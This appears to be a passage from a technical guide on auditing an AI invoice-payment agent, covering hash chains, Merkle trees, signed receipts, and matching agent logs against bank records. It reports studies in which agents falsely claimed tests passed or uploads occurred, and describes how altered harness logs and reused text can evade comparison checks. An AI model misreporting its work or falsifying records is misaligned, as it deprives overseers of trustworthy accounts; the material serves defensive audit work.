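Farley's format has an optional field that records whether the gate ("policy-block") or the model ("agent-refusal") refused. Whoever signs the record chooses the value. The company should require every refusal record to make this distinction, as the `denied_by` field does in the record for the €740 invoice, and should count the two kinds separately. Otherwise, 60 model refusals and 2 gate refusals would look like 62 uses of an enforced limit.

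A model may issue a tool call and then decline in words, as in the *Before Retrieval Begins* tests. When the harness logs a model refusal, the auditor should therefore also check the gate's log for a tool call from the same turn.

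## Making logs and receipts hard to alter

Someone hiding an attack on the gate can relabel a denial as an error, or delete a denial along with its attempt, and the monthly counts will still add up. A tamper-evident log makes such later changes detectable, but only if someone other than the log's writer holds a small piece of evidence.

### A three-entry hash chain

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

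A program signs a record by computing a signature from the record and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that record, but cannot use the public key to produce such a signature.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three constructed entries from the gate's log, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

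| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow a €430 payment | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Deny a €740 payment | 7c1e | b25a |
| 3 | Allow a €250 payment | b25a | 04f9 |

If someone changes "deny" to "error" in entry 2, the entry's hash becomes e817, which doesn't match the stored b25a. If they replace the stored hash too, the link from entry 3 breaks, because entry 3 still contains b25a. They then have to correct entry 3, which changes its hash to 9d30. In a longer log, they would have to recompute every later entry.

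Whoever controls the software that writes the log can easily alter an entry and rebuild the hash chain, since a computer can calculate thousands of hashes in a fraction of a second. Signing the entries doesn't help if the same software can use the signing key, because it can sign the new versions too, and the rebuilt chain then passes every check.

### Checkpoints and timestamps

The company can make a rebuilt chain detectable by regularly giving an outsider, such as an auditor, a checkpoint containing the number of entries and the latest hash. If the auditor received "3 entries, 04f9" on the evening of March 12, a chain whose third hash is 9d30 doesn't match the checkpoint.

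A checkpoint also exposes deletions from the end of the log. Without one, someone could delete entry 3, and the first two would still link correctly. Farley considers this the most important deletion to guard against, because the newest record is often the one an operator wants to hide. He also warns against storing the checkpoint next to the log, where the same person could delete both.

Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be altered. At 1,000 requests a month, the gate logs about 48 decisions per working day, so a daily checkpoint leaves up to 48 unprotected until the evening. An hourly checkpoint reduces this to about six.

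The company can also send the latest hash to a timestamp authority, which signs the hash together with the time and never receives the log itself. If someone rebuilds the chain on March 20, they can only get a timestamp from March 20 or later. A timestamp shows that a version existed at a certain time, but a dishonest company could timestamp two versions on March 12 and decide later which one to show. Giving the auditor each checkpoint the same day prevents this by committing the company to one version.

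*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) describes software that combines these methods. The software signs one checkpoint covering the latest hashes of all its chains, has outside authorities timestamp it, and publishes a copy to external storage.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a later checkpoint, an auditor has to follow the chain through every entry in between. A Merkle tree makes this much shorter. It combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. That last hash, the root, serves as the checkpoint. For four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the tree looks like this:

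```
          root
         /    \
       ab      cd
      /  \    /  \
     a    b  c    d
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the second entry, the log's operator sends the auditor the entry and two hashes, a and cd. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, combines a and b to get ab, and combines ab and cd to get the root. If this root matches the checkpoint, the entry is in the log.

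Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries has 20 levels of pairing, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so the proof needs 20 hashes:

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

With a hash chain, a proof for the oldest entry would need at least one hash for each later entry, or about 33.6 MB. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, in a log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 MB with a hash chain but took 3 KB with the paper's tree.

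A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with the same entries as an older one. Suppose the auditor kept the root of the four-entry log, which has since grown to eight entries. The operator sends one hash covering the four new entries. The auditor combines it with the old root, and if the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes need a few more hashes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) illustrates the purpose of these proofs with the example of an operator who might add a record today and remove it tomorrow.

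The two proofs help only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a new entry can alter it without being caught. In their design, whoever submits an entry immediately passes the resulting checkpoint to auditors. The auditors also compare checkpoints with one another, because an operator could otherwise show the auditor and the bank different logs that are each internally consistent.

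The invoice agent's gate makes about 12,000 decisions a year. A computer can recheck a chain of that length almost instantly, so a chain with outside checkpoints is enough for the company's own auditor. A tree is more useful when many customers share a log, or when the company wants to prove one entry to a supplier without revealing the others.

### What a transparency service adds

A transparency service logs other people's signed statements and gives them proof that it has recorded each one. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a general design for such services, known as SCITT. The IETF published it in June as RFC 9943, a proposed standard. The design focuses on statements about software, such as lists of components, and the drafts by Kamimura and Munoz adapt it to AI systems.

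The gate could register its denial of the €740 invoice as follows:

1. The gate signs the record and sends it to the service.
2. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts.
3. It adds the record to its log.
4. It returns a signed inclusion proof, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline.

The RFC calls this proof a receipt, but here "receipt" means the gate's own signed record. The service must also register its policy in the log, so auditors can check whether the service followed it.

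Registration shows that the gate's key signed a statement, but the statement may still be false. The gate can also choose which statements to submit. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise people to reject any statement without proof of registration from a service they trust. The payment tool could apply this rule by refusing to pay until it receives a registered "allow". The rule doesn't expose a denial that the gate never submitted, because no tool is waiting for one.

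The RFC allows a company to register the same statement with several services. Munoz notes that a company may also run the service itself, as his software's operator does. In that case, the company still needs to send checkpoints to an outsider, because otherwise it could rebuild the log.

### Decision receipts and permits

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose different receipts for an agent's actions. Farley, from ScopeBlind, defines a signed decision receipt, and Munoz, from Keel API, defines a permit with a matching closure record. Both work for vendors, and the IETF has adopted neither draft. These formats record individual decisions, unlike the delegation receipts described earlier, which a user signs before the agent starts.

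| | Signed decision receipt | Permit and closure record |
|---|---|---|
| What it binds | Tool, decision and time, with optional hashes of the policy and the tool's input | Decision, policy and a hash of the request body, then recorded hashes of the request sent and the responses |
| Who signs | The system that issues the decision | The permit's issuer signs both records |
| What the auditor must still trust | That the system applied the policy and enforced the result | That the issuer's software sent the request it had authorized |

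#### The decision receipt

Farley's policy hash covers a list of the policy files, with a separate hash for each file. If the company publishes the files, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm which rules a receipt refers to. This is stronger evidence than a version number, since somebody could change the rules without changing the number.

The format bans raw tool arguments to protect private data, so receipts for payments of different sizes could look alike, as with the minimal AIMS entry. The optional hash of the tool's input would distinguish them, so the company should require it. The draft also allows a preview of the input's first 256 characters next to the hash. For a payment, this would probably include the amount and the bank account despite the ban on raw arguments, so the company should leave the preview out.

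A receipt can also include evidence signed by someone else, so the warehouse could sign a statement that an order arrived. Farley counts this as independent evidence only if the auditor gets the warehouse's public key separately and establishes that the receipt's signer does not control that key. Even then, the statement isn't tied to one decision, so the same delivery could appear in receipts for two payments.

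#### The permit and closure record

Munoz's design lets an auditor check whether the request sent matches the one authorized. Before sending a request, the issuer hashes its body and signs a permit containing the hash. Afterward, it signs a closure record containing hashes of the request as sent, the service's response, and what the agent's software received. The auditor compares the two request hashes, which should differ if, for example, the gate authorized €430 and the software sent €4,300.

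In Munoz's reference software, however, the second request hash is copied from the first rather than computed from what the software sent, so the two would match even if the software had sent something else. Comparing them can still reveal that somebody later replaced one of the records. A separate check blocks a changed request before it leaves, but that check doesn't produce a signed record, so the auditor has to trust that it worked. Munoz discloses this limitation and also reports that the software does not yet produce signatures in the format his SCITT profile requires.

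The hash covers the request's body but not its web address or method, which matter for payments. Munoz's companion draft, *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), suggests adding a signature over these parts, but the reference software doesn't do this.

The software also removes fields that change between attempts, including idempotency keys, before it computes the hash. If it sent the €430 payment twice with different keys in the body, both requests would match the permit, and the bank could pay twice. For payments, the signed record should include the key.

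### Proving authorization without revealing the request

Both formats ask the auditor to trust the signer's word that a request met the policy. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose replacing that trust with a mathematical proof. They separate several kinds of evidence, which for one payment would support these claims:

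- **Identity:** the request came from the invoice agent.
- **Delegation:** the finance manager gave the agent authority to pay suppliers.
- **Authorization:** this €430 payment met the policy in the circumstances at the time.
- **Execution:** the software then made this payment.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next.

One proposed model uses a zero-knowledge proof for authorization, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the agent's software could prove that a payment was at most €500 without disclosing the amount or the supplier. The verifier receives the agent's public identifier, hashes of the request and its context, the policy version, a one-time number and the time, but not the request itself. The proof is tied to all of these values, so nobody should be able to reuse it for another agent, request or policy. The arguments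 for these properties are still informal sketches.

In 20 runs of a prototype with a small policy on a desktop computer, generating a proof took 352 milliseconds on average, after 62 milliseconds of preparation, and checking it took 309 milliseconds. These times include starting the program, so the cryptography itself was faster. The proof was 805 bytes. The prototype would be fast enough for 12 payments a day, but proofs for more complex policies would take longer.

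The prototype leaves out several parts of the model:

- It doesn't bind the context, which would have to include the day's running total. It therefore couldn't prove compliance with the €5,000 limit.
- The policy is built into the proof program, so a change to the rules requires rebuilding it. The verifier doesn't receive a policy version.
- The proof system needs a one-time setup that verifiers have to trust, and nobody independent has audited the prototype's proof program.
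- Nothing ties the proof to what the software does next. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest trusted hardware or signed execution receipts for this, but leave it as an open problem.

An auditor who is allowed to see the payment records can recompute the policy decision, including the daily total, which is simpler than using a zero-knowledge proof. The proof makes more sense when the verifier must not see the data, such as when a company has to prove compliance to a competitor.

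### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who steals the gate's signing key can produce false receipts that pass every signature check. The company should therefore keep the key away from the agent and its harness, in hardware or a separate signing service that lets the gate use the key but not copy it. As with DPoP keys, an attacker inside the gate could still request signatures until the company removed the attacker. Birkholz and colleagues also require a separate key for each purpose, so the key that signs receipts should not sign access tokens.

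The auditor must get the public key from a trusted source outside the receipt. Otherwise, a forger could sign a receipt with a new key and attach the matching public key. Farley prohibited relying on attached keys after a public test of an earlier draft exposed the problem.

If someone steals the key, every receipt signed with it becomes suspect, but outside checkpoints can show which receipts existed before the theft. Suppose the theft happened on March 20 and the auditor has a checkpoint from March 19. The thief can sign a receipt dated March 10, but it won't be in that checkpoint. The company should rely only on checkpoints from before the earliest date the theft could have happened, which may be long before anyone noticed it.

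Signatures also have to stay secure for as long as the company needs the records. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which both companies are now adopting faster than planned. Farley's format requires support for an older signature method, Ed25519, but recommends one of the NIST standards, ML-DSA-65, for new systems. The company should use ML-DSA-65 for records it must keep for years, and should have old checkpoints timestamped again with it while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

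### Personal data, secrets and retention

A tamper-evident log is a poor place for personal data, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The company can instead keep the details in an ordinary database and log only their hashes. However, an outsider may be able to guess an amount from its hash, as with the €740 denial.

In Farley's format, the software adds a salt, a random value of at least 16 bytes, to each field before hashing, so an outsider who doesn't have the salt can't test such guesses. The company can reveal one field, such as the amount, by providing that field's value and salt and an inclusion proof, while the other fields stay hidden.

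To erase a field, the company deletes the value and the salt everywhere. The hash stays in the log, so the chain still passes its checks, but the hash no longer helps anyone, including an auditor, recover the value. Somebody could therefore use erasure to hide an embarrassing payment, so the company should set its retention periods in advance and log each deletion. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others are gone.

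Passwords and keys can also end up in a log by accident. Munoz's software removes known credential fields before it computes a hash, but it can't detect a password pasted into an ordinary message. If a secret gets into the log, the company should replace the secret, because outsiders may already have copies of the log.

Even if the invoice agent's log contains only salted hashes, someone who can read it could count the entries and learn how busy the agent was each day.

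### What tamper evidence guarantees

The hash chain and timestamp guarantee that an entry has not changed since an outsider received the first checkpoint covering it, but not that the entry was correct. If the gate records a €430 payment as €43, they will preserve the wrong amount.

It also does not show whether any entries are missing. A payment that bypassed the gate has no entry, and every proof about the other entries remains valid. Munoz acknowledges that a transparency log does not close this gap and that comparing the log with independent records can only reduce it.

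## Checking the agent's log against an independent record

An auditor can find a payment that bypassed the gate only in a record that neither the agent nor its harness controls, such as the bank's. Zhao, whose definition of an auditable claim the company already uses, proves that nothing else can replace such a record.

### Two histories with the same log

Suppose the agent's log lists two payments, each with an approved purchase order. The agent may have made only those two payments, or it may also have made a third with no approved order and left it out of the log. The log is the same either way, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases on the claim that every payment had an approved order. The only safe verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent made the third payment and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not.

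Zhao's proof of this uses a simple model with four assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. This party writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it. The audited party cannot change or forge its records.
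- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.
- A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Three results follow:

- **Coverage:** no sound rule can return "supported" if the agent could have taken a forbidden action without changing any independent record that the auditor reads.
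- **Authorization:** if the policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, the independent records must show that approval for every action. An approval that only the agent's software logged is not enough, and neither is one that leaves out the amount.
- **Completeness:** signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot make up for missing coverage, because they all remain valid when an action never enters the log.

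The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is unrealistic, since faulty or compromised software can write anything. Without that assumption, the agent's log is still not enough evidence on its own, because the auditor has even more possible histories to rule out.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the bank's record shows that the agent made a payment, and a complete record of approvals has no approval for it, the claim that every payment was approved is false, no matter what other evidence is missing. If the bank's record shows 242 payments by the agent in March, one without an approval is enough to contradict the claim. Supporting it requires matching all 242 to approvals and showing that the agent had no other way to pay.

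### Five states of evidence for one claim

Zhao illustrates these results with a constructed case. A firm's document agent summarizes the files in one folder and emails documents. The firm states that a person approves every external email. Zhao turns this into the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve, in advance, a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash.

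The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment itself.

| State | Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's list of tools and its approval settings | March claim undecidable | Settings do not record what the agent sent |
| B | For email tx-19, all three logs agree, and the server logged a person's approval four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy | Three separately written records match |
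| C | For email tx-23, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway logged delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | March claim contradicted | A confirmation in the agent's interface is not a grant |
| D | For email tx-31, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | The lost log may have contained the grant |
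| E | The agent's signed log lists three emails, and the gateway's lists four from the same account | Fourth email undecidable | Other people may have used the account |

The settings in state A do reveal one problem. The agent can email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer.

The verdict in state C depends on the server's log being complete for the whole period when somebody could have approved tx-23. If the hour lost in state D fell within that period, the missing grant would no longer prove a violation. The verdict also does not show that the user objected to the email, since the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the framework that Zhao extends, treats missing logs as a normal part of running agents, so auditors should expect cases like state D.

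In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the shared account. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could narrow down these explanations.

### What agent software records today

The harness's log can at least expose false statements by the model, because the harness writes the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their session logs. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only read and searched files. Another reported uploading its changes, but its log contained no upload command. The invoice agent's message in the chat channel is therefore poor evidence that it paid an invoice.

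Nothing similar checks the harness itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited 16 open-source agent frameworks, most of them for coding. A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. No framework kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log that the software itself wrote. A model from another company also found no such record, although it gave partial credit to one more framework. No people checked these particular verdicts, and the audit left out closed-source products such as Claude Code.

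Dai and colleagues then gave a coding agent, aider, a hash-chained record and changed the software so that it wrote false entries while it ran. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model. In the other 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which reported that every test had passed. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the software wrote. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a design for tamper-evident agent logs, acknowledges the same limit: once an attacker controls the agent's machine, the design can protect earlier entries but cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

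Records can also lose content without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When GPT-5.5 sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. It also failed to record calls it rejected for an unsupported argument. The log was missing 37 of 412 tool calls, across 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent did not run the calls it rejected, so the missing calls were mostly attempts that never ran. An auditor who used this log to count refused requests would undercount them.

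### Whether a careful reader can tell

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record, using records from five coding agents on 14 tasks. They copied 115 records and altered each copy by removing, rewriting or adding one entry. For example, they changed a failed test to a passed one. The readers were three language models and a panel of 20 people, and no reader saw the original next to its altered copy.

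| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged so many records as altered. These rates would be hard to use in an audit, because if one record in 100 were altered, only about 9% of the records Claude flagged would really be altered, and about 2% of those Gemini flagged.

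The models were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the code. They named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, but in at most 17% when they had only the finished code. A fluent and correct explanation of a run therefore doesn't show that the reader has verified the record. The models also overstated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

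Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked the models directly whether a record was faithful, Claude labelled 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and 7 of the 14 with a missing reply. DeepSeek labelled 11 of 14 honest records unfaithful, but only 8 of the 14 with a missing reply. Newer models may detect clumsier changes, but by Zhao's argument, no reader can detect a change from the record alone if an honest run could have produced the same record.

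### A ledger outside the harness

Every harness has to call a model and act on its environment. Dai and colleagues added a separate logger at each of these two points. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. A monitor logs every program that starts and every file that changes. Both write to a ledger separate from the harness's own record.

Software then compares the ledger and the record in both directions. It splits them into units, each of which is a message from the model, the arguments of a tool call or the output of a tool:

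- If a unit is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness left it out.
- If a unit is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented it or changed its text.

The comparison matches exact text and needs no judgment from a language model. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines to split its records into units. Some formats also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes, such as error messages.

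The comparison caught all 28 falsified aider runs. The next tests were harder because the software read one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would. The last column of the table counts clean records that appeared to contain invented or changed text.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five coding agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the original exemptions |
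| Three coding agents using GPT-5.5 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more coding agents using GPT-5.5 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 early false alarms had a harmless cause. The final tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy does not see it. The team had exempted this output in one format and later extended the exemption to two more. Because the team wrote some exemptions after reading these records, the figure of 1 in 115 is probably too favorable.

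The GPT-5.5 tests are fairer because the team fixed the rules and exemptions before the first run. There were no false alarms in 84 records, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, even if every run counts as independent. The rules flagged all 199 clean records when the team compared each one with the ledger from a different run, so they were not simply too lenient. In the last row, the original script found only three of one agent's eight omissions, and the team found the other five after correcting how the script read that format.

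The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 clean records. These flags were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped the tool calls described above.

### What the ledger missed

In the first test, the comparison found 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. Three of the five missed fabrications repeated text already in the ledger, and the other two were in parts of the record that the rules did not cover. In the first GPT-5.5 test, one missed rewrite changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final tool output, which is never sent back to the model.

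An attacker could evade the comparison by repeating genuine text. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 fabrications that would escape notice. The comparison caught all 65 that contained new text and missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the text appeared in the ledger. A stricter version, which lets each ledger entry match only once, with few exceptions, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one agent. The stricter version is essential for payments, because a copied entry for €430 would otherwise match the same bank payment as the original.

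In another experiment, the harness misled the model too, by changing a failed test result to a pass before the model read it. The proxy therefore logged the false result. The monitor had logged the test program's exit code, which signals success or failure. Checking that code exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. A faulty invoice harness could also report a rejected payment to the model as accepted, and only the bank's record would reveal the error.

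These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes each. The comparison checks only whether the harness recorded events accurately. An auditor still needs the policy and the approvals to determine whether those events were allowed.

### Choosing a second writer

Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action. The natural choice is the service where the action takes effect.

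| Invoice agent's action | Second writer | What its record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Bank | Whether an employee approved the order |
| Look up a purchase order | Purchase-order system | What the agent did with the data |
| Read a message | Mail provider | Whether the message misled the model |
| Post to the chat channel | Chat provider | Where the agent got the information |

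*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and each service write their own records. The service must record the request it received, not the agent's description of it. If a bank receives an instruction to pay €430, it should record €430, even if the agent's log says €43. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expired in November 2026.

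The bank has no record of refused payments, so checking them requires a record kept by someone else. The model provider may keep a copy of every reply, including the tool call requesting a €740 payment. An auditor could match each payment call in the provider's copy with an attempt in the gate's log. If a call had no matching attempt, either the request never reached the gate, the gate lost the record or somebody deleted it. This check would miss requests from a thief who used the agent's credentials without the model.

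### Sharing an identifier

The two records need a common identifier so that an auditor can match their entries. In the design by Kuehlewind and Birkholz, all records of one task share a trace identifier, and each record also names the event that led to it. For the €430 payment, the gate's entry could include these constructed fields:

```json
{
  "request_id": "0305-017",
  "trace_id": "task-5108",
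  "parent_id": "mail-8812",
  "action": "PayInvoice",
  "amount": 43000
}
```

The gate passes the request identifier to the bank as the payment reference, and the bank's entry returns it:

```json
{
  "payment_id": "B-55120",
  "reference": "0305-017",
  "client": "invoice-agent",
  "amount": 43000,
  "accepted": "2026-03-05T14:05:10+01:00"
}
```

The gate should create the identifier, because a model could repeat an old one or make one up. An auditor could try to match payments by amount and time instead, but similar payments are easy to confuse. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a method that estimates the true number of actions from incomplete logs. In one simulated environment, the estimated range contained the true number in 94.6% of trials when he matched records by exact identifiers, but in 40.1% when he matched them by what the actions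 did.

Matching records by identifier also avoids problems with clocks. Shaw matched requests to decisions this way in his fault tests, so slow answers and small time differences could not produce false matches.

### Matching both ways and explaining the leftovers

Suppose the gate's log for March has 242 allowed payments, and the bank's record has 241 payments under the agent's client identifier. The totals differ by only one, but matching the identifiers gives a different picture:

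| Result | Payments | What the finance staff find |
|---|---|---|
| In both records, same details | 237 | Nothing to explain |
| In both records, different amounts | 1 | The gate recorded €43 and the bank paid €430 |
| Only in the gate's log | 2 | The bank rejected them |
| Only in the gate's log | 1 | The bank accepted it just after midnight on April 1 |
| Only in the gate's log | 1 | The payment software crashed before sending it |
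| Only in the bank's record | 1 | The gate had allowed it late on February 28 |
| Only in the bank's record | 1 | An employee used the agent's client identifier |
| Only in the bank's record | 1 | No explanation yet |

The auditor must check both that each logged payment reached the bank and that each bank payment has a log entry. The first check alone would miss the last three rows, and the second alone would miss the payments that the gate allowed but the bank never made. The auditor must also compare the amounts and payees within each pair, because two entries can share an identifier and still differ.

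The unexplained payment does not by itself disprove the claim that the gate approved every payment, because the gate's log may be incomplete. The verdict is "undecidable" until the finance staff know how the payment was made. They can check whether the credential broker supplied access for it. If it did, the gate probably approved the payment and lost the record. If it did not, the agent may have found another route, or somebody may have stolen the bank key.

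Each unmatched entry needs a person assigned to investigate it and a deadline, or the entries will pile up until nobody investigates them. The company should match the records daily. A payment that bypassed the gate also bypassed its €5,000 limit, so if the company compared the records only monthly, a thief could keep making payments above that limit for weeks.

### Estimating what every record missed

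An action could be missing from both records. In *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording agents' actions, trusted software numbers every entry on each channel, so a lost entry leaves a gap in the numbers. This works only for channels the software watches. In one of Theodoro's simulations, 5% of actions bypassed the gateway and never received a number, and the range calculated from the numbers almost never contained the true total.

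Theodoro's own method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the gate's log and the purchase-order system's log have 855 lookups in common. Another 45 are only in the gate's log, and 95 are only in the purchase-order system's. The gate's log contains 855 of the 950 lookups that the purchase-order system recorded, or 90%. If the gate also caught 90% of the lookups that the purchase-order system missed, the 45 it recorded are 90% of 50, so about five are missing from both:

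45 × 95 / 855 = 5

This calculation requires the two logs to lose entries independently. Theodoro tested a version of the method on a live system by repeatedly stopping the software that forwarded its logs. Using two activity logs and a record of the system's final state, he estimated a range that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Counting the 23 other runs he excluded for technical problems as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both.

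The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The range then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. Tools that run many operations in one call also cause problems. When no log listed those operations separately, the success rate was 75.9%.

The company could use such an estimate to check whether its logs are losing many entries, but not to support a claim about every action, since any of the five missing lookups might have broken the rules. The method also gives little protection against an attacker who deliberately avoids both logs.

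### Who controls both records

Whether a record is independent depends on who is checking it. The finance director may trust the log of a mail gateway that another team runs. A supplier or regulator has to treat the whole company as the audited party, because its managers could order both teams to change their logs. They can therefore count the bank's record as independent, but not the gateway log.

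The ledger in the *Hearsay* experiments has the same problem, because whoever runs the system could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls in the first GPT-5.5 test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two agents they tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. A company planning to rely on a provider's records should check what the provider keeps and for how long. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

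The employee's payment in March showed that shared accounts weaken even an accurate record, so the agent needs its own client identifier at every service, not only at the bank.

The company must also close routes that neither record covers, such as a second bank account. According to an IETF draft that Shaw quotes, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record, so evidence that these routes are closed comes from examining and testing the system. Dai and colleagues ran the GPT-5.5 tests inside a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in the 84 runs of the first test.

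### Storage and privacy

A second record does not have to take much space. In the first GPT-5.5 test, the ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the harness's own records. The team's version used 2.78 times as much, because two of the agents rewrote their whole record at every step and the ledger kept each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

Privacy is a bigger concern, because a full copy of the model's traffic would include suppliers' emails and bank details. The company can share only hashes and keep the contents elsewhere, as with the gate's own log. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also suggest this.

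Shared identifiers can reveal information too. If the mail provider, the bank and the chat provider all receive the same trace identifier, they could combine their records to follow one task from start to finish. To prevent this, the company can give each service a different identifier and keep the list that connects them, or encrypt the shared identifier so that only the auditor can read it. Even a single reference can reveal how busy the agent was. From "0305-017", the bank could guess that this was the agent's seventeenth request on March 5. Using random references avoids this.

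## Testing the limits and auditing them from outside

The bank's record can show that the invoice agent stayed within its limits in March, but not that anything would have stopped a larger payment. Perhaps the daily total never came near €5,000, nobody presented a revoked token and the policy engine never crashed. Somebody has to try to exceed the limit, present a revoked token and crash the policy engine to learn how the system responds.

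### A test plan for the invoice agent

Before sending a test request, the tester should write down the expected decision, log entry and effect at the bank. Enforcement and logging can fail separately, so a correct decision does not prove that the log entry and the effect are correct.

This hypothetical plan covers the main limits. Unless otherwise noted, each payment is for an approved order and goes to the account on file.

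| Test | Expected decision | Expected record | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €500.00 | Allow | "Allow" under policy version 3 | One payment of €500.00 |
| Pay €500.01 | Deny | Denial, amount above limit | No payment |
| Pay minus €1.00 | Deny | Denial, invalid amount | No payment, and no change to the running total |
| Pay €300.00 when the day's total is €4,700 | Allow | "Allow", with a new total of €5,000 | One payment of €300.00 |
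| Pay another €0.01 | Deny | Denial, daily limit reached | No payment |
| Send four €250 payments at once when the total is €4,700 | Allow one, deny three | Four attempts, each with one outcome | One payment of €250 |
| Pay €100 to an account not on file | Deny | Denial, payee not on file | No payment |
| Change a purchase order | Deny | Denial, action not permitted | Order unchanged |
| Pay €100 with an expired token | Reject | Rejection, token expired | No payment |
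| Pay €100 with a revoked token, after the longest permitted delay | Reject | Rejection, token revoked | No payment |
| Pay €100 while the policy engine is down | Refuse | Attempt with the outcome "error" | No payment |
| Pay €100 while the log's storage is down | No decision | Nothing during the outage, then a marker for the gap | No payment |

The plan includes payments that should succeed, because a gate that refused everything would pass every other test. Pairing the requests also helps identify why one was refused. If €500.00 goes through and €500.01 does not, and the requests are otherwise identical, the amount limit caused the refusal. A single €740 request could be refused because the order lacked approval, and the tester might wrongly attribute the refusal to the limit.

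The tester should send most of these requests directly to the gate under the agent's identity, because a model asked to make a forbidden payment might decline and leave the gate untested. A few tests should still start with an invoice in the mailbox, to check that the harness sends its payments through the gate.

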